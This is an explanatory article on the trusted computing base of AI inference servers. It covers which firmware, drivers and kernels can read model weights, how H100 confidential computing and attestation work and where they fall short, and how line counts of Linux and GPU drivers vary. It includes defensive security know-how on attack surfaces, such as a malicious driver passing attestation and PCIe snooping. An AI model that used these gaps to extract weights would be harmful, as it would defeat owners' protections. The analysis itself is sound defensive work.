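# Measuring the trusted computing base of an AI inference server: code size, closed firmware and vulnerability history

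## What an inference server must trust with a model's weights

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break a stated security property. An inference server is a single machine that runs a trained AI model for users, using a host processor and one or more accelerators. An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), that does the model's arithmetic and stores the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, in its own memory. Anyone who copies the weights and the model's architecture can run the model without its owner's consent, so the security property at issue is the secrecy of the weights. Engineers can measure the TCB's size by counting lines of source code, bytes of closed-source programs, entry points open to an attacker, or publicly recorded flaws.

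A server must decrypt a model's weights to use them, because inference consists largely of matrix multiplication, which needs the actual values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore bases its design principles on the assumption that the weights are fully decrypted. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is not yet mature enough for models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. A readable copy of the weights therefore stays in the machine for as long as the model answers requests, and the TCB includes everything that can access that copy.

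### The layers of software

Nine layers of software and firmware run on the machine that holds the weights. The table lists them from the program closest to the model down to the circuit board.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Serving program | Loads the model, takes in users' requests and returns the outputs |
| Container runtime | Starts the serving program inside a container, which limits the files, processes and devices the program can see |
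| User-mode driver | Libraries, such as those of NVIDIA's CUDA platform, that run inside the serving program and turn its requests into GPU commands |
| Kernel-mode driver | Controls the GPU with full operating-system privilege |
| Host kernel | The core of the operating system, usually Linux; shares out processor time, memory and devices |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into several virtual ones; some servers run without it |
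| GPU firmware | Programs on small control processors inside the GPU |
| Board firmware | Starts the machine before any operating system loads; part of it stays active afterwards |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | A small separate computer on the server board, for remote administration |

The GPU firmware is less familiar than the rest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on NVIDIA's H100. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a control processor, initialises the chip and manages its resources. Its firmware ships with the kernel-mode driver. At start-up, the driver passes the firmware to another control processor on the chip, which checks NVIDIA's signature before the GSP runs it.

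NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel-mode driver but keeps the user-mode driver and the firmware closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this by intercepting traffic between components and reading patents. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) reports that AMD and Intel publish driver source for some of their platforms.

### From storage to accelerator memory

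**Storage.** The weight file is stored encrypted, typically in cloud storage, and a separate key management service holds the key. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the server proves its identity to the key service, receives the key over an encrypted channel and only then decrypts the file. The storage system and the network handle only ciphertext, so a failure or compromise of either doesn't expose the weights. The key service, however, must be trusted, because an intruder who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account can find the encrypted file, edit one access policy and decrypt everything without touching the inference server.

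**Host memory.** Once the serving program has decrypted the file, a plain copy sits in the host's memory, and this is where the list of possible readers is longest:

- The serving program can read it, and so can every library loaded into that program, the user-mode driver included, because they all share one address space.
- The container runtime normally runs with administrator rights, which are enough to inspect the memory of the programs it starts.
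- The host kernel can read the memory of any process. The kernel-mode driver runs inside the kernel with the same privilege, as does every other driver there, whether or not it has anything to do with AI.
- The hypervisor sits beneath the kernel. The AI company Cohere, in Cohere's *Security Model*, warns customers that the infrastructure provider who supplies it can read anything in host memory.
- Board firmware loads before the kernel and can alter it, and the part that stays active runs in a processor mode the kernel cannot observe.

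Network cards and disks commonly read and write memory without involving the processor, so a compromised device can also reach the weights unless the host restricts which addresses it may use.

**The PCIe link.** The weights then cross PCIe, the connection between the host and its accelerators. The kernel-mode driver sets up the channels, the user-mode driver requests the copy, and dedicated copy engines on the GPU move the data. In an ordinary configuration, the data cross unencrypted. No new layer of software gains access to the weights at this step, but someone with physical access to the hardware might. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic.

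The weights must be unencrypted in accelerator memory for the model to run. PCIe devices expose their registers and memory to the host through address windows called base address registers, and on a GPU in its ordinary mode, a host administrator can read device memory through those windows. The GSP firmware can read that memory too. Evidence for this comes from confidential computing mode, in which hardware encrypts and isolates a virtual machine and its GPU from the host's software. That mode closes the direct window, so the driver must request data from the GSP, which fetches, encrypts and returns them. Gu and colleagues logged 453 such reads over the life of one virtual machine.

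It is less clear whether the BMC belongs in the trusted computing base. Gu and colleagues include it among the routes by which an attacker could change a GPU's configuration, which is a lesser capability than reading weights. The argument for counting it is that it can also alter other things, above all the board firmware.

### What "trusted computing base" means

In *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report for the research organisation MITRE, Nibaldi (1979) defined a trusted computing base as all the access control mechanisms for an operating system. These mechanisms had to check every access to data, protect themselves from tampering, and be simple enough to verify.

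Designers at the time hoped that one small program, the security kernel, could enforce all of a system's security. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used the example of a printer queue to explain why one program was not enough. On a military system, the queue program runs at the highest classification so that it can read everyone's files. It should delete each file after printing it, but the kernel forbids a highly classified program to modify less classified files, because doing so could leak secrets to people with lower clearance. The designers therefore exempt the queue program from the rule, making it a "trusted process", and security no longer depends on the kernel alone. Rushby argued that to guarantee security, one must verify the kernel and all the trusted processes together, and this combination is the trusted computing base. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted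 Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, also described the kernels themselves as tending to be large, complex and unstructured.

The US Department of Defense (1985) included the concept in an official standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book, which grades computer systems from division D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). Its glossary broadens the definition to all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware, firmware and software. The standard also acknowledges that the TCB of a general-purpose machine may include the whole operating system.

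*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the TCB as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount "that can misbehave without affecting security". Its example is a digitally signed message. The reader can check the signature, so the systems that stored and carried the message are outside the TCB. Likewise, the systems that store and carry an encrypted weight file are outside the TCB for secrecy.

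For a model's weights, the test of consequences is more useful than a strict reading of Nibaldi's definition. The strict reading might leave out the CUDA libraries, since nobody designed them as a protection mechanism, but the test of consequences clearly includes them because they run in the same address space as the decrypted weights. Nibaldi saw this difficulty and warned that untrusted software running in the most privileged part of a machine can subvert the controls there.

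The word "trusted" is misleading because it means that security depends on a component, whether or not that component is trustworthy. GPU firmware is trusted as soon as it can read the weights, however carefully or carelessly it was written. The signature check at start-up confirms that NVIDIA issued the firmware but doesn't show whether it has flaws.

### The argument for a small base

Nibaldi advised designers to keep operations out of the TCB unless they were strictly related to security, and this advice has hardly changed since. *Improving System Security Through TCB Reduction* (Kauer, 2015) sets out the reasoning so that readers can check each premise.

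1. Flaws grow with code. Kauer takes one defect per thousand lines as the mark of good-quality software. A Debian Linux system for cloud computing needs about 14.5 million lines by his count, which implies some 14,500 defects. Stripped to essentials it needs 1.2 million, which still implies 1,200.
2. The capacity to audit does not grow with code. Formal verification and automatic bug-finding did not scale to millions of lines when Kauer wrote.
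3. One flaw can suffice. A single exploitable defect in the operating system can give an attacker control of all the software on the machine. Rushby had made a similar point about the "weakest link" nature of security.

It follows that the way to make a system safer is to have less of it.

Suppose a TCB contains *n* defects and an attacker has an independent chance *p* of finding and exploiting each one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a figure chosen for illustration, an attacker facing 14,500 defects is practically certain to succeed. With 1,200 defects the chance is still about 70%. With 100, which corresponds to the 100,000 lines that Kauer aimed to get below, it is about 10%. On these assumptions, removing more than nine-tenths of a very large code base lowers the attacker's chance by only about 30 percentage points, and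 most of the benefit comes once the code base is already small.

The argument's assumptions are generous. Defects are not spread evenly through code, attackers do not try them independently, and most are of no use to an attacker. The second premise also depends on the available tools, so it weakens as verification gets easier. Whether larger components actually produce more vulnerabilities is an empirical question.

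### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Kauer's figures count bugs, which are behaviours that the programmers did not intend. A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to break a security property. An exploit is a working program or procedure that does so.

A kernel-mode driver that miscalculates the length of a buffer has a bug. The bug is a vulnerability if a program inside a container can choose the length and so read kernel memory beyond the buffer. An exploit for stealing weights would also have to trigger the flaw repeatedly without crashing the machine, locate the weights in memory, read out what may be hundreds of gigabytes, and get them off the server.

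Public records mainly cover the middle category. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known software vulnerability its own number. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, and a CNA is often the product's maker, as NVIDIA is for its own drivers. The maker then has a lot of influence over whether flaws are listed as one entry or several.

Many entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attack needs, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. It describes the flaw in general, without accounting for any particular machine. A flaw that lets a remote attacker crash a server can have a high score without putting the weights at risk of theft.

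Vulnerability totals also depend on what is counted. For 2013, Kauer reports 170 new CVE entries for the Linux kernel. That year, Microsoft published 334 vulnerabilities in 106 bulletins, and Debian warned of 771 across 154 packages. Ranking the three by these numbers would make little sense, because Debian's total covers a whole collection of software while the Linux figure covers one kernel.

### Which quantity should stand for risk?

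Researchers still use code size, the traditional measure of a trusted computing base, to compare designs for isolated execution. Wang and Oswald call it a common metric but caution that it is unreasonable to compare the security of two designs by size alone.

*3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* lists seventeen possible measures, including system calls, open network sockets, binary size and the amount of memory shared with other processes. Improving one can worsen another. A programmer can halve the number of functions in an interface by giving each more parameters, or shrink a binary by moving code into shared libraries, but it is far from clear that either change would make an attack harder.

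The same article describes a software project whose team had cut its TCB down to one tiny, carefully checked component, but the complete Linux distribution around it was no more trustworthy than before. The team had measured something real without saying what it was protecting or from whom. This is easier to state for an inference server, which must protect the weights from anyone who might copy them. It is still an open question which measurable quantity, if any, rises and falls with the chance that someone succeeds.

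## Deciding which components count

A server's trusted computing base depends on the security property, the adversary and the machine's configuration. Changing any of these changes the list of components, so a figure for an inference server's base means little until someone has specified all three.

Which components count depends on the security property, because different people handle different secrets. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a reference architecture for proprietary models that relies on the operator of the physical machines for availability, since the operator can always cut the power, but doesn't give the operator decrypted weights or model keys. The developer of the application that forwards users' prompts is part of the trusted computing base for the prompts' secrecy, but never receives the unencrypted weights.

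The adversary determines which components one must assume are hostile. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao describe the Linux kernel's traditional threat model, in which the main attacker is an ordinary program on the machine, and the hardware, firmware and bootloader are trusted. A company that rents servers and does not trust the provider cannot use that model, because the provider controls the firmware and often the kernel as well.

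### The inclusion test

In most cases, a component belongs in the trusted computing base if a hostile version of it could read the weights. It could do so by reading memory that holds them, by obtaining the key that decrypts them, or by altering another component that can do either. The last route makes the test recursive. Board firmware is in the base because it can change the kernel, and anything that can rewrite the board firmware is in the base too.

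The test is strict because it assumes that an attacker fully controls the component, regardless of whether an attacker could reach it. Most flaws give an attacker much less control. The choice of adversary still limits which components count. For example, a tampered memory module could read the weights on an ordinary server, but that matters only if the adversary can open the case.

### Three set-ups

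On a single-tenant bare-metal server, one organisation has the whole machine and runs its operating system directly on the hardware.

In the second set-up, a hypervisor runs an ordinary virtual machine (VM) and passes the GPU through to it, so software in the VM can use the GPU as if it were plugged in there. The VM, or guest, has its own kernel, and the GPU driver runs inside it.

The third set-up is confidential computing mode. On the processor side, it relies on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, to encrypt the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.

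| Component | Bare metal | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program and its libraries | In | In | In |
| Container runtime | In | In | In |
| User-mode driver | In | In | In |
| Kernel-mode driver | In | In | In |
| Guest kernel, bootloader and firmware | Absent | In | In |
| Host kernel | In | In | Out |
| Hypervisor | Absent | In | Out |
| Board firmware | In | In | Out |
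| BMC | In, through board firmware | In, through board firmware | Out |
| Processor firmware that isolates VMs | Not in use | Not in use | In |
| GPU firmware | In | In | In |

On bare metal, the trusted computing base includes every layer of the stack. Passing the GPU through to an ordinary VM makes the base larger, because the security of the weights then depends on two kernels and a hypervisor. Virtualisation may well protect tenants from one another, but it adds software that can read the weights.

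An ordinary VM cannot protect the weights from a hostile operator, because the operator controls a component that can read them. Shrinking that component from a million lines of code to a thousand would not help.

### How the H100 enters confidential computing mode

Kleen and Reshetova write in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* that the main goal of TDX is to remove a guest's need to trust the host and the hypervisor. A GPU complicates this because it is a separate computer, connected by a link that the host can tap. Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's solution on a single H100 passed through to a VM under SEV-SNP.

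Three small control processors on the chip do most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only memory inside the GPU and checks the firmware that follows.
- The GSP, besides managing the chip as it does in ordinary mode, negotiates encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts material arriving from the VM and wipes GPU memory before reuse. It also appears to set up the compute protected region, the large part of GPU memory that the host cannot read.

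**The boot order.** Each stage checks the next before handing over control.

1. On boards that carry one, an external security chip starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own read-only code then authenticates it again.
2. The kernel-mode driver, running in the guest, unpacks a small loader and the main GSP firmware into unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the loader's address together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
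3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies the signature and starts it.
4. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.
5. SEC2 comes last. An NVIDIA engineer gave this order in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, but the handover from GSP to SEC2 takes place inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not watch it.

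The host can tamper with firmware stored in unprotected memory, but the altered copy would fail verification. That memory can therefore stay outside the trusted computing base.

The public accounts disagree on some details. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* matches steps 2 to 4 and describes the same path, without SEC2, for NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips. Gu and colleagues read NVIDIA's driver code as suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. They also infer that SEC2 produces the signed report of the GPU's state, while the engineer on the forum said that a partition of the GSP signs it. These disagreements don't change which components belong in the trusted computing base, because hostile code on any of these processors could expose the weights.

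The driver and the GSP use the standard SPDM protocol to agree on a master secret, then derive 44 keys from it. Six keys protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines. The copy-engine keys differ by direction and by whether the sender is the kernel or an application.

To load the weights, the user-mode driver gets its keys from the kernel-mode driver, encrypts the data and puts the result in a staging buffer that the host can see. A copy engine then fetches the data and decrypts it into the protected region. Gu and colleagues inferred part of this route.

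Asad and Grunseid (2026) found supporting evidence on a newer chip in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. While moving 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the guest, they recorded decryption calls totalling 8.44 GiB in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL therefore handles the guest's plaintext, so it belongs in the trusted computing base alongside NVIDIA's own libraries.

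A firewall on the PCIe link blocks the host's direct access to GPU memory and to all but a small fraction of the control registers.

Before sending secrets to the GPU, software in the guest requests an attestation report to check that the device is genuine and runs the expected firmware. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at manufacture. The GPU signs the report with a second key, which it derives at boot from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware.

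A verifier in the guest checks a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It also queries NVIDIA's servers to check whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the hashes in the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

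### What leaves the base and what stays

The host kernel, hypervisor and board firmware are no longer part of the trusted computing base. Neither are the host's memory chips and the PCIe link, which now carry only encrypted copies of the weights.

The whole guest VM stays in the trusted computing base. Gu and colleagues call the confidential VM a critical part of that base because it holds the data before it reaches the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) also counts the NVIDIA driver inside the guest as trusted, along with firmware on both the processor and the GPU.

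An ordinary VM has two kernels in its trusted computing base, the host's and the guest's. Confidential computing mode removes the host's, which leaves one, the same number as on bare metal. The guest kernel may be smaller than a bare-metal kernel because it needs drivers for fewer physical devices, but the larger benefit is that the model's owner, rather than the cloud provider, chooses it.

A host outside the trusted computing base still supplies the guest with interrupts, device data and the time of day. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that the host could take over the guest kernel by sending malformed input. Code that could safely trust input from the hardware on bare metal must now treat it as untrusted.

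Confidential computing also adds new firmware to the trusted computing base. On Intel machines, a signed program called the TDX module sits between guests and the hypervisor, and on AMD machines a separate secure processor plays a similar role. This firmware has had flaws. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on weaknesses in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on weaknesses in Intel's TDX, all published between 2022 and 2026.

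The boundary also depends on the hardware generation. The H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted, on the assumption, Yang and colleagues explain, that nobody can tap memory stacked inside the chip package. When several H100s share a model, traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, is also unencrypted, so the switch chips that carry it could read it. In normal inference this traffic is mostly intermediate results, but it would also include any weights that one GPU copied to another. NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both the memory and NVLink, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

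### What attestation covers

Keeping the host out of the trusted computing base depends on attestation. The host loads the guest's firmware, kernel and start-up options and could alter them, so the weights' owner must check what is running before releasing the key. The owner checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, and can easily overestimate what the GPU's report proves.

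NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values under the name "driver". A developer investigating the H100 assumed that these were hashes of the driver's kernel modules. While working on something else, the developer compiled and loaded a modified module, and verification still passed. The thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's forum contains the developer's account.

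The forum reply explained why. The GPU measures the firmware in its flash memory, the settings in its fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. It does not measure the kernel-mode driver itself. The "driver" values describe firmware that ships with the driver. The GPU could hardly measure the driver, since the driver runs in the guest's private memory, which the GPU cannot access.

This gap matters because the driver negotiates the keys. A malicious driver could tamper with the negotiation or the encryption while the GPU still accurately reports correct firmware, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of TDX and H100s on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS.

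The processor's report has to supply what is missing. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential VMs in clusters, a hash taken before the guest starts covers its firmware, kernel, initial filesystem and application software. This hash covers the driver only if the driver is already in the image. CENSUS's test machines installed their drivers by script at first boot, so a hash taken at launch would miss them. The remedies are Linux features such as IMA, which records hashes of files as the system loads them, and dm-verity, which checks each disk block against a known hash.

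The two reports must also describe the same machine, because a dishonest host could otherwise pair a good report from one GPU with a guest that uses another. Intel's combined check did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so CENSUS linked the reports by hand. The team put the hash of the guest's connection certificate into the processor's report, then requested the GPU's report over that connection.

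Even perfect attestation leaves the base as large as before, flaws included.

### Removing the operating system and the driver

In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the parts of the trusted computing base that NVIDIA's design keeps. The GPU driver still runs in their system, but small supervising programs check what it does, so the driver no longer has to be trusted.

The driver runs in a separate "sandbox" VM, on top of a small hypervisor that acts as a security monitor. The monitor intercepts every command from the driver to the GPU. It forces the driver to follow a known start-up sequence and tracks which application owns each page of GPU memory, so the driver cannot give one application's page to another. A second monitor runs inside each application's VM, at a higher privilege than the guest kernel. It encrypts data on its way to the GPU and allows only approved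 GPU programs to run.

Before approving a GPU program, a validator reads its machine code and tries to prove that every memory access stays within a permitted region. Where it can't prove this, the developer has to add a check that runs alongside the program. The trusted computing base also excludes the compiler, because the validator examines the compiler's output.

The remaining trusted computing base consists of the two monitors, the validator, a supporting runtime and the GPU's signed firmware. By the team's count, it is 18 times smaller than the Linux-based equivalent. The design slowed the language model BERT by about 2%. While modelling the start-up sequence, the team also found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which the driver's developers confirmed and fixed.

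The prototype is far from a production server. It ran on an AMD RX6900XT, a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and the largest language model the team tested had 124 million parameters. The sandbox VM did not yet have SEV-SNP protection. AMD published no specification of the start-up sequence, so the team recorded a normal start and treated the recording as correct. They also found adapting the software framework PyTorch to use approved GPU programs harder than getting the programs approved.

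A more basic problem for anyone protecting weights is that Mai and colleagues leave the guest's Linux kernel out of their count, even though it runs at the same VM privilege level as the application. If the application decrypts the weights in its own memory before sending them to the GPU, a hostile guest kernel could apparently read them there. The kernel would then belong in the trusted computing base under the inclusion test, and including it would undo much of the reduction.

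Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that removes all software on the main processor from the trusted computing base. Only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the host just forwards ciphertext. The H100 does not work this way, because software in the guest must handle the plain weights to encrypt them for the GPU.

### Borderline cases

The BMC is in the base on bare metal or with an ordinary VM, because it controls the board firmware. In confidential computing mode, an attacker might use the BMC to install different GPU firmware, but signature checks should reject anything that NVIDIA did not sign. The external security chip described above controls updates to the GPU's flash memory, so it is in the base on boards that have one.

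The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which addresses each device can use, is the usual way to keep network cards and disks away from the weights. On bare metal, the kernel programs the IOMMU, and the kernel is already in the trusted computing base. But Mai and colleagues point out that one PCIe device can sometimes bypass the IOMMU by sending requests straight to another, so the host must also disable such transfers.

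In a confidential VM, devices can read only the encrypted contents of shared buffers, so a network card stays outside the trusted computing base. This may change with Trusted I/O, a newer set of standards that lets an approved device read the guest's private memory directly. Under Intel's version, the guest must first accept the device into its trusted computing base. Transfers would then be faster, but the guest would have to trust the device's firmware.

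Build tools belong in the base under the inclusion test, even though they never run on the server, because a hostile compiler could insert code that copies the weights. It makes sense to count them separately, since they face different attackers and an owner can check their output. The best check is a reproducible build, in which independent parties compile the same source and get identical files.

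CENSUS found two obstacles. One build script reused an old software environment if it found one, which could change the result. Google also provided a way to verify the guest's start-up firmware but did not provide its source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the firmware is Google's standard version but cannot learn what it does.

Whoever holds NVIDIA's signing key can produce firmware that every H100 will accept, and that firmware could read the weights. CENSUS explains that Intel's provisioning service can derive the private key that certifies the processor's reports on each machine, so Intel could sign a false report that passed every check. CENSUS calls this unlikely, but the design does not prevent it.

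Many customers also rely on a vendor's online service to check reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) treats the host's owner, operating system and hypervisor as untrusted, but lists Intel's service, Trust Authority, among its trusted components. CENSUS advises customers to compare the service's result with the original report, and found an innocent bug in the service during testing.

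These signing and checking arrangements meet the inclusion test as clearly as the kernel does. They consist largely of key storage, staff and procedures inside a few companies, so an inventory can list them but cannot measure their size in lines or bytes.

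## Counting source lines in the drivers and the host kernel

The Linux kernel and the kernel-mode GPU driver are two large parts of an inference server's trusted computing base. Both have public source code, so anyone can count their lines. But published counts range from about 1.5 million to 43 million lines for Linux, and from 1.6 million to more than 6 million for AMD's driver, mostly because people chose to count different things.

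### What a line counter counts

An invented function from a GPU driver shows how far the possible counts can diverge:

```c
/* Start the clock. */
static int start_clock(struct gpu *g)
{
#ifdef CONFIG_OLD_CHIP
        write_reg(g, OLD_CLK, 1);
#else
        write_reg(g, CLK, 1);
#endif

        return 0;
}
```

The function takes up 11 physical lines of text in the file. One is a comment and one is blank, which leaves nine lines of code. If the person building the driver switches off support for the old chip, the compiler receives only five of the nine, and only two of those five (the register write and the return) describe an action. If nothing else in the driver calls the function, the compiler leaves it out of the finished program.

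cloc, short for "Count Lines of Code", is the usual tool for the kernel, and it would report nine lines of code here. It sorts physical lines into blank lines, comments and code, without checking which lines a particular build would use. The manual page, Debian's *cloc(1)*, describes some further rules that affect the totals. A line containing only a brace is code unless the user filters such lines out. If two files are identical, cloc counts one of them. It can skip files generated by tools such as GNU autoconf, but only if the user asks.

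cloc also has to work out what language each file is in, and it sometimes gets this wrong. In a thread on the Linux news site LWN, jhoblitt (2026), in *Lines by C vs Rust*, asked whether the kernel really contained Clojure, a language nobody would expect to find there. An LWN editor replied that cloc seemed to have misread some configuration files. That error involves about a hundred lines, but a similar one affects two million.

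A count can also start from the finished program. *safeL4* (2026), which presents a small operating-system kernel written in Rust, reports a "linked code size", the number of source lines that the program refers to after the toolchain has linked its parts. This measure leaves out unused code and includes library code that a count of the project's own files would miss. In the Rust systems it compares, two of Rust's standard libraries accounted for a large fraction of the trusted linked code.

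### Why Linux appeared to jump to 43 million lines

In February 2026 the Linux news site Phoronix ran cloc on Linux 7.0-rc1, the first release candidate. Ferramentas Linux's *The Linux Kernel's Colossus* (2026) breaks the count down into 29.6 million lines of code, 4.7 million of comments and 5.0 million blank, for a total of 39.2 million.

By July, headlines put Linux 7.2 at 43 million. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributed that number to cloc as well, which would mean that the kernel had grown by almost a tenth in about four months. It hadn't. A technology writer who signs as sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four counters on the same copy of 7.2-rc1:

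| Tool | Total lines | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| cloc | 40.4 million | 30.5 million |
| tokei | 42.6 million | 32.4 million |
| scc | 42.6 million | 32.5 million |
| `wc -l` | 43.2 million | Not separated |

The 43 million comes from `wc -l`, a command that counts the lines in every file, whatever the file contains. Device Tree files, which describe the hardware on a circuit board, account for almost all of the gap between cloc and the other two source counters, because cloc does not recognise them by default. When sk forced cloc to include them, its total rose by about 2.1 million lines and nearly matched the others.

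The Linux kernel grew about 3% between 7.0-rc1 and 7.2-rc1, from 39.2 million lines to 40.4 million, as measured with cloc. Comparing counts made with different methods can make the kernel seem to shrink. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported 40.06 million lines for version 6.14-rc1, while Phoronix's cloc count a year later was 39.2 million.

sk recommends tokei as the more accurate tool, and for the size of the whole source tree that seems right. For an inference server it matters less, because Device Tree files mostly describe embedded boards and a typical x86 server makes little use of them. cloc's total happens to be closer to what such a server needs, though for no good reason.

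cloc counts 30.5 million lines of code in kernel 7.2-rc1, of which about 28.4 million are in C, C headers, assembly or Rust. Another 1.6 million are in JSON, YAML and reStructuredText, which are formats for data and documentation. These files don't run on the machine, so a risk estimate based on the line count should exclude them.

### AMD's driver and its register headers

AMD's driver directory in the Linux source tree contains the graphics driver, AMDGPU, and the compute driver, AMDKFD. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, depends on AMDKFD. Phoronix's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* gives 5.94 million lines for Linux 6.19 and 6.05 million for 7.0-rc1, of which 5.2 million are code. By these counts, the driver makes up 15% of all lines in the kernel and nearly 18% of the code. For 7.2-rc1, sk put the total at 6.35 million lines.

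Most of these lines are definitions rather than logic. According to Ferramentas Linux, header files account for about 4.4 million of the 6.05 million lines, and AMD's internal tools generate most of them from the hardware specification. The generated headers describe the chip's registers, the small storage locations through which software controls it. A typical line names a register's address or the position of one setting within it. The compiler substitutes the number wherever the driver's C code uses the name, and a definition that no code uses adds nothing to the compiled driver.

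AMD adds a new set of headers for each generation of chips, so the line count grows even when the driver's logic changes little. *Linux Kernel 7.2 RC1 Released* (sk, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said AMD register definitions made up a third of the 7.2-rc1 update.

The scc results suggest that C headers contain little logic. Besides counting lines, scc estimates complexity, roughly by counting the places where a program can branch. In all of 7.2-rc1, C headers hold 30% of the C code lines but only 2.5% of the estimated complexity. AMD's 4.4 million header lines are about two-fifths of the kernel's total.

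Without headers, AMD's driver has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 6% of the lines in the kernel's C source files. Counting headers greatly increases the estimated number of defects: Kauer's rule of one defect per thousand lines would predict about 6,000 in the full directory and 1,600 in the C files. The lists of constants in the headers are unlikely to contain the other 4,400. A wrong constant can cause a fault, for instance by sending a write to the wrong register, but Kauer's rate describes ordinary programming, not generated tables.

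Leaving out every header undercounts the code slightly, because some headers contain short functions that the compiler copies into the driver. Excluding only the generated register headers would be more accurate.

### NVIDIA's open kernel modules

NVIDIA develops its driver outside the Linux tree, so no count of Linux includes it. NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* lists five modules, which are pieces of code that the kernel can load while running:

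- `nvidia.ko` is the core driver.
- `nvidia-uvm.ko` manages memory shared between the processor and the GPU.
- `nvidia-modeset.ko` sets display modes.
- `nvidia-drm.ko` connects the driver to Linux's own graphics system.
- `nvidia-peermem.ko` lets network cards transfer data directly to and from GPU memory.

The figure in circulation for all five, 935,000 lines, comes from an unofficial review, *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* (2025). The review covers version 580.95.05, from October 2025, but introduces the figure as the size of NVIDIA's first open release in 2022. The total is less precise than it looks because it adds four rounded minimums: "200,000+" for the layer that connects to Linux, "150,000+" for shared libraries, "500,000+" for the core and "85,000+" for display.

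Some of the review's details are wrong. It lists `nv.c` at 159,862 lines but the entire group of files that includes it at 38,762. The larger number may be the file's size in bytes. The 935,000 figure is therefore only good enough to show that the driver is nearer to one million lines than to a hundred thousand or ten million. NVIDIA publishes the source with every release, so anyone who needs a better number can count the lines in the exact version they use.

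NVIDIA also ships a proprietary version of the modules. According to its documentation for driver 595.84, NVIDIA builds both versions from the same source, so a line count of the open modules is a fair guide to the size of the closed ones. The newest servers use the Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms, which require the open modules (Armstrong, 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*).

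### Why counts of the same driver differ by a factor of two

Headers are the main reason, accounting for nearly three-quarters of AMD's lines. They can double the count even for a much smaller driver. *Glider* (2014), which describes a redesigned driver for an older Radeon card, reports 36,000 lines for the driver's trusted part with headers and 18,000 without.

The next factor is the age of the count. AMD's driver grew from four million lines to six million in less than four years, so an old figure can be a third too low even if it was correct at the time. Comments and blank lines make a smaller difference, at about 14% of AMD's total.

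People also include different code when they count the driver. Phoronix's count leaves out the separate driver for AMD's oldest cards and all of ROCm's user-mode libraries. The libraries belong in the trusted computing base too, and someone who counted everything AMD supplies as "the AMD driver" would get a much larger number.

### Reducing the count for one server

A given machine runs almost none of the Linux source tree. The following estimate is for a bare-metal x86 server with NVIDIA GPUs. It starts from version 6.14-rc1 because Tom's Hardware gives the share of processor-specific code for about the same date.

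| Stage | Lines left |
|---|---|
| Whole Linux tree | 40.1 million |
| Without code for other processor families | About 36 million |
| Kernel code that a typical server uses | About 1.5 million |
| With NVIDIA's five modules added | About 2.4 million |
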